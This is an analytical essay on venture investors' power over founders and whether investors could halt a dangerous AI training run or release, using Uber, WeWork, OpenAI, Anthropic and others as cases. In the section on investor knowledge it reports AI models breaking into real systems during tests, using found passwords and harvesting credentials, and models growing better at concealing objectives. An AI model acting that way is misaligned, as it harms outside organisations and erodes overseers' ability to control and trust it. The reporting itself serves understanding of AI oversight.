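An investor who forces out a bad chief executive shares the benefit with every other shareholder but bears most of the burden alone, including partners' time, legal fees and a quarrel with the founder. In August 2017 Pishevar valued Benchmark's stake in Uber at $8.4 billion, so a 10% fall in Uber's value would have cost the firm $840 million. An investor with a hundredth of that stake would have lost $8.4 million, which might not justify a campaign. Small investors do best if they leave the campaign to someone else, but if they all reason this way, there is no campaign.

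Accordingly, the investors who led these campaigns held large stakes. Benchmark owned 13% of Uber, Coatue about 10% of Stability AI, and SoftBank and its Vision Fund 27% of WeWork. Gerstner's firm owned less than 0.1% of Meta and only published an open letter, which costs little. Investors who can sell their shares, as T. Rowe Price did at WeWork, have even less reason to fight.

Concern for their reputation probably deters investors from removing founders more than the direct cost does. *Risk-Seeking Governance*, by Broughman and Wansley, presents a model in which venture firms compete for founders by promising them early cash if the startup grows, job security if it struggles and a soft landing if it fails. A firm known for keeping these promises can invest on better terms, but it monitors its companies less and suffers more when one of them does badly. Some firms have even adopted policies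 of never removing a founder, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder Friendly*.

Such a policy can make financial sense despite looking reckless, because a few companies produce most of the returns from venture investing. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) cites a study of more than 22,000 venture-funded startups in which 75% ended up worth nothing and only 0.39% sold or went public for $500 million or more. A firm that misses one of those few because founders distrust it can lose far more than it would save by replacing several mediocre chief executives. Broughman and Wansley point out that people outside the bargain between founder and investor bear some of the resulting risk without being paid for it.

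*Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) names Uber, WeWork and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as companies where venture investors were "unable or unwilling to prevent founder misbehavior". Investors did remove the founders of Uber and WeWork, but they acted late.

Some investors can be stricter with founders than others. *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes research, based on interviews with professional financiers, that linked the replacement of chief executives to investors' experience, reputation and industry connections. Founders may want money from such firms even if they fear them, which would help explain why Benchmark was willing to confront Kalanick. Lawsuits may also make it more expensive for investors to do nothing. Epstein observes in *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* that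 when a startup goes wrong, its investors are often sued too, especially the richest ones.

### Evidence from larger samples

Most founders have far less power than the founders of Uber and WeWork had. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2025) reconstructed the boards of 7,780 venture-backed startups between 2002 and 2017. At the first financing, founders and other executives controlled the board at 47% of startups. By the fourth, investors controlled it at 62%. Between those rounds, neither side had a majority on many boards, so an independent director held the deciding vote. Startups were 19% more likely to have such a director from the first round if one of their investors had often replaced chief executives elsewhere. This suggests that both sides plan for a fight over the founder's job.

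Investors control fewer startup boards than they used to, however. They controlled 60% of boards after the second round among startups first financed in 2003, but only about 25% among those first financed in 2013. This is partly because founders needed less money. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, so some startups no longer had to buy expensive hardware, and Ewens and Malenko found that investor control fell more in the industries that benefited most. Their result, which is based on thousands of companies instead of five, supports the idea that investors' power comes largely from a founder's need for cash.

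Few founders keep control for long after an IPO. In *Do Founders Control Start-up Firms that Go Public?*, Broughman and Fried (2020) followed 18,000 startups. At those that went public, 60% of founders were no longer chief executive by the IPO, and only half of the rest kept the job for another three years. When a startup received its first venture financing, the chance that its founder would have real control of a public company for three years was 0.4%, in large part because most startups never go public. The study covered startups first financed between 1990 and 2012, so it missed many of the founders who benefited from the later spread of supervoting shares.

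*CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) is the most direct test of whether high-vote shares protect a chief executive. It covers 79 venture-backed American companies that went public between 2002 and 2020 with high-vote shares for insiders. It matches them with 158 similar companies that had one class of shares, and tracks the chief executives of both groups until July 2025.

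| | High-vote shares | One class of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in the job after the IPO | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Chief executive's average voting power at the IPO | 25.6% | 6.7% |
| Lost the chief executive through a sale or delisting | 16% | 32% |
| Changed chief executive for other reasons, excluding illness and death | 38% | 39% |

Chief executives with high-vote shares lasted longer, but only because their companies were less likely to be bought. A founder has good reason to resist a sale, since he loses his special shares as well as his job. He loses less by resigning, because he can keep the shares and often a seat on the board. Of 31 chief executives who left the job without a sale at companies with high-vote shares, 21 kept some role at first, 16 of them as chairman, and four later got the top job back. Kalanick and Neumann were therefore fairly typical in giving up the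 job of chief executive before they left the board.

Chief executives were much more likely to be replaced after poor results, whether or not the company had high-vote shares. The chance of a change was 18–19% after a year in which the company's share performance relative to its industry was in the bottom fifth of the sample, and 4–5% after a year in the top fifth. The chief executive's own voting power made no clear difference. Chief executives left more often where venture investors had held more of the votes at the IPO, but Aran and colleagues found no sign that these investors responded more sharply to bad performance.

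This is stronger evidence than the older comparison of 58% with 62%, but companies choose their share structures, so the two groups may differ in ways that the matching did not account for. The estimates are also imprecise. Aran and colleagues calculated that poor performance caused 66% of all departures at companies with high-vote shares and 59% at the others, but the true figure for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 46 percentage points lower to 56 points higher than for the second. More importantly, only 11 of the 79 chief executives had a majority of the votes, so we can learn very little from the study about founders with as much power as Zuckerberg. It is still good evidence that extra votes alone do not make a chief executive safe.

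### Whether removing a founder helps the company

Investors also hesitate to remove a founder because they may be wrong about the founder. Ewens and Marx examined 11,929 venture-backed startups founded between 1995 and 2008, and about 15% of them replaced a founder. The startups that did so performed worse than the others, but perhaps only because investors tend to replace founders when a company is already in trouble.

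To get around this, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law in 14 states on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from joining a rival. Stricter enforcement made it harder for startups to hire an experienced executive, so they replaced fewer founders, whether or not the business was struggling, and they replaced more when a state relaxed enforcement. Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder raised the chance of an IPO or an attractive sale. The benefit was greater when the founder had held a top job and when he left the company altogether. The method isn't conclusive, because the same laws affect whom else a startup can hire, and that could change its prospects directly.

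Other studies are less encouraging. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) found that among 4,172 Danish startups, those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) found that losing senior managers harmed young British companies. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide) used the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs to measure how much a startup depends on one person. The deaths did large and lasting damage, reducing sales at larger startups by about 60% on average.

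These results can all be true, because investors choose which founders to replace and usually have a successor in mind, whereas founders die whether or not they run the company well. Together, the results show that *L*, the company's value without the founder, can easily be lower than its value with him. Most of OpenAI's investors evidently thought this was true of Altman, and used their influence to bring him back.

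### What the record leaves out

Uber, WeWork and OpenAI are famous largely because their chief executives were forced out, so they cannot show how often investors try to remove a founder and fail. Including Meta only partly corrects this. Aran and Pollman also discuss founders who kept power until it was too late, such as Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos, whose shares carried 100 votes each, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX for a long time without a conventional board. Both companies collapsed amid allegations of fraud. Investors would look much weaker in a study that started with cases like these.

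Private pressure is an even bigger problem for judging how strong investors are. Coatue's letter to Stability AI stayed secret for five weeks, and most of the messages about OpenAI's board became public only because Musk sued. There may be no record of a founder dropping a plan after a quiet call from an investor, which would make investors look weaker than they are. There may also be no record of the times a founder refused and the investor let the matter go, which would make investors look stronger, and nobody knows which kind of omission is more common.

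The companies' own explanations are of little help. Aran and colleagues found press releases or news reports citing poor performance for only about a third of the departures that did not involve a sale. They estimated statistically that poor performance caused roughly 60% of all departures. The two figures cover slightly different sets of departures, but the gap suggests that many chief executives who appeared to retire or move on had lost the confidence of their investors or directors.

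## Whether investors could stop a dangerous training run or release at an AI lab

Stopping one dangerous decision is in some ways harder than removing a founder. Investors would have to know about the decision in time, want to stop it, have some means of doing so, and act before the harm was done. They are less likely to meet all four conditions than any one of them. If, for illustration, they had a 70% chance of meeting each condition after meeting the ones before it, they would succeed only 24% of the time.

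At Uber and WeWork, newspapers had been covering the scandals for weeks or months, and the investors themselves stood to lose billions. A dangerous training run might get no press coverage and might not threaten the investors' money.

### Whether they would know

Investors learn about most decisions at a lab after they are made. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave prospective shareholders an unusually full account of its risks before its IPO in November 2026. The risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

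Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Shareholders could read about this only after the tests were over.

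A board seat helps investors less than one might expect. Benchmark had one at Uber but said it did not know about Levandowski's discs when it approved Kalanick's extra board seats. Listing a lab's shares gives its investors more documents but fewer frank private briefings. American securities rules generally forbid a listed company to give important news to selected investors first unless they agree to keep it confidential, and investors who agree cannot legally trade on it.

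The lab may not know whether a model is dangerous either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. A fund manager reading the quarterly accounts cannot tell what a model is doing if the people testing it are unsure.

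Outside evaluators could give investors a source of information other than management, if they publish what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

### Whether they would want to stop it

Shareholders have good financial reasons to fear a disaster. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* called misbehaving AI models "a real investment risk". The analyst expected this risk to appear as legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment or lost trust among business customers. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warned that a serious accident at any leading lab could bring a backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. A fund that owns shares in several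 labs therefore has a reason to restrain the most reckless one.

Liability is a weaker restraint than it looks, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and a new model would add $100 billion to its value if nothing went wrong. If something did go wrong, the lab would go bankrupt and people outside it would suffer $50 trillion of harm. Let *q* be the chance of disaster. On average, shareholders gain from the release as long as

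(1 − *q*) × $100 billion > *q* × $1 trillion,

which is true whenever *q* is below 1/11, or 9.1%. If the shareholders also had to bear the outsiders' losses, they would gain only when *q* was below about 0.2%. At a 2% risk, they can expect to gain $78 billion while everybody else can expect to lose $1 trillion. The example ignores the model's benefits to its users, which would justify accepting somewhat more risk, but those benefits would have to be enormous to close the gap.

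Lawsuits cannot close this gap, since victims can collect no more than the lab owns. Insurance might, because insurers would charge a riskier lab more. But according to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue and no investor could profit from having foreseen it. Investors would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason for caution, but that reason does not appear in the returns by which their clients judge them.

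Venture funds have another reason to favour risk. Broughman and Wansley argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that founders are often more cautious than their investors, because a founder has most of his wealth in one company while a fund spreads its money over many. For example, 40 startups might each have a choice between being worth $1 billion for certain and taking a 5% chance of being worth $40 billion, with nothing otherwise. A founder who gambles will probably end up with nothing. A fund that holds shares in all 40 does twice as well on average if they gamble, and has only a 13% chance of ending up with no winner. On this theory, the promises that venture firms make to founders are partly meant to persuade them to take such gambles, rather than to restrain them.

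The theory fits early investments much better than late ones. Somebody who buys into a lab at a valuation of more than $1 trillion cannot hope for a fortyfold gain and has a great deal to lose. Large pension and index funds ought to be the most cautious investors, because they also own stakes in nearly everything else and a catastrophe would damage the rest of their portfolios.

Investors face pressure to favor speed, though. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures, Mills reported. It has also committed to some minimum payments for computing, regardless of demand for its products. A delay that reduced sales would not reduce those payments, and missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading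 of the filing, concluded that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research, and that the company will not slow down much on its own.

The IPO gives some evidence of what investors want. Ten weeks earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague had put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Anthropic still sold its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and the price rose on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $1.5 trillion valuation was well below the $2 trillion first expected, according to a Financial Times article relayed in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion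 Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). Some buyers may have wanted a lower price because of the danger, but a lower price would only compensate them for the risk, not reduce it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which could help an investor who did want restraint. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce this duty if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At the IPO price, about 24,100 shares would meet the $2 million threshold.

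Such a suit would be hard to win. The law protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement could have approved the decision. The duty is probably more useful as a defence for directors who slow down voluntarily and then face angry shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the duty.

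### Who controls the labs

Five labs show how much informal power investors have in late 2026. Two of them, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, are private and disclose little, so their entries are based mainly on reports from 2025.

| Lab | Who controls it | Need for new money |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, with a majority of votes | Low for now, after a $75 billion IPO in June 2026 |
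| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, and a trust that elects most directors | Low for now, possibly very large later |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit that appoints the board | High; still trying to complete a funding round |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, through extra votes on the board | High |
| Safe Superintelligence | Led by Ilya Sutskever; voting terms not public | Total, until it has something to sell |

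Musk's position most resembles Zuckerberg's. SpaceX merged with xAI early in 2026 and then raised $75 billion from the public, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*. Scott (2026), in *SpaceX (SPAX) IPO Gives Musk Majority Control While Investors Face Losses*, adds that shareholders have limited legal rights, which would make it harder to sue as Benchmark did. The merger also weakened the leverage investors had from financing xAI. An investor who objected to something at xAI could once have refused to fund it, but would now have to sell shares in a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service.

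Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders therefore do not need the usual kind of supervoting shares. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the strategic partners holding most of the non-voting stock include Amazon and Google. Public shareholders have the remaining 49.9% of the votes, and Anthropic told them they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

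Investors' best chance would be a disagreement among the founders. If a majority of the seven cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Even then, shareholders would vote on matters such as the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose, not on a training run.

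The trust has the strongest formal power to intervene, because a board with a majority of its nominees could dismiss the chief executive or order a halt. In October 2026 its four trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

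Anthropic's founders also have less to lose from a falling share price than Neumann had. Each owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of them, which would leave each with about 0.28%. If a fight with investors cut Anthropic's value by a third, or $500 billion, the shares a founder kept would lose $1.4 billion. A founder with a quarter of the company, as Neumann had at WeWork, would lose $125 billion. In the earlier model of the founder's choice, this makes it much harder to push a founder out by threatening the company's value. The founders would presumably also care about the money they had promised to charity, but they might well believe that keeping control of a powerful technology mattered more to the world than that money.

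Investors also could not easily cut off Anthropic's cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, and it raised another $79.4 billion before fees from the shares it sold itself. But he puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly four times that total. Mills gives $750 billion, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases alone. Anthropic hopes to pay for this out of sales, which reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If sales grew more slowly than it hoped, it would need money from investors or lenders again, and they could attach conditions.

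Murati and Sutskever both took part in the fight over Altman's job, and both later founded their own labs. Murati's lab, Thinking Machines, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Press reports that year said that her vote on its board outweighed those of all the other directors combined, so investors could not outvote her there. She still lost staff, including two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

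Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, and Sutskever became chief executive that summer after a co-founder, Daniel Gross, left for Meta. In the long run, a lab with no sales depends entirely on investors. But Sutskever chose this plan partly to escape commercial pressure, so investors who pressed him would probably ask for a product sooner.

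OpenAI is the large lab that most urgently needs investors' goodwill. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but had not gone public by early December. In September it set out to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and extended the deadline, with only about $11 billion secured, Faisal reported. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, the fund that had asked Mostaque to resign.

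These investors had leverage because OpenAI was $9 billion short of its reduced target. They reportedly objected to the valuation and to OpenAI's need for cash. Some may also have worried about safety, but they could push for a lower price without asking for a safer model.

### SoftBank's condition on OpenAI

Investors have already used money to change how OpenAI is governed. In the spring of 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, to be paid in stages. If OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year, SoftBank could reduce the total to $20 billion.

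Investors wanted the restructuring because it would replace their capped interests with ordinary shares, which are easier to value and to sell in an IPO. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement and had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before the deadline, and SoftBank paid the rest.

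Financing leverage worked here for reasons that would seldom apply to a dangerous model. SoftBank wrote its condition into the contract, gave OpenAI about nine months to meet it, and could easily tell whether OpenAI had done so. OpenAI's management also wanted the change, so the condition mostly helped management against people who preferred the old structure.

SoftBank did not get everything that investors might have wanted. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general, and the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors. While investors pressed for better financial terms in the same negotiation, the attorneys general obtained commitments on safety, including a committee with authority to halt a release.

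An investor could adapt SoftBank's method to safety, for example by making its next payment depend on outside evaluators approving the lab's containment of its models. That would give the lab a reason to act before an emergency, and investors would not have to judge a model themselves. But a sought-after lab can take money from an investor who asks for less. Such a condition is most realistic when money is scarce, as it was for OpenAI in late 2026, or when all the main investors insist on it.

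### Whether there would be time

The earlier revolts look fast only if one counts from the final demand.

| Company | From the start of serious trouble to the outcome | From the decisive demand to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Four months | Hours |
| WeWork | Six weeks | Two days after SoftBank's plan became public |
| Stability AI | About 14 months | Five months |
| OpenAI | Four days | Less than two days after the staff letter |

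Scandals and a failed share sale had already weakened Kalanick and Neumann, but investors who discovered a dangerous training run would have no such advantage. They would have to establish the facts, find allies and agree on what to threaten. OpenAI's crisis moved faster only because the staff revolted. Even removing the chief executive would not end the run, because his successor would still have to order a halt and might not want to.

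A training run can last for weeks or months, so in principle investors have time to object. They have much less time to object to a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If the company publishes the model for download, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion, it cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

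Danger may also arise before a release. Anthropic's four models broke into real systems while the company was testing them. According to Mills, the company has warned that autonomous work could move faster than human reviewers can monitor. An investor who waits for the launch announcement may therefore be too late.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how much faster a lab's own management can act than its investors. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, about a quarter of the time between WeWork's prospectus and Neumann's resignation. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it could now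 stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The event that led to the September pause happened inside the lab, which leaves open whether investors asked for either pause, approved of it or knew about it beforehand. An investor could also have privately asked a lab to delay a model, and outsiders might not have heard of it. Without evidence either way, the pauses cannot count as examples of investors restraining a lab.

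Altman seemed to regard shareholders as a possible obstacle to caution. In September he told Fortune that going public would be "ill-advised" given "everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of capability. He added that the company needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", Ma reported. He also had commercial reasons to wait. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Markets were volatile, and SpaceX's shares had fallen soon after an initial jump. Still, if Altman had expected shareholders to demand more caution, he would have had less reason to delay going public.

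A government can act without investors' consent. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog essay published later that month while they were still offline. The essay distinguishes withdrawing finished models from pausing work on the next one. A company can keep training new models while its current ones are suspended, and its shareholders have a strong reason to want the new ones soon because the company is losing sales.
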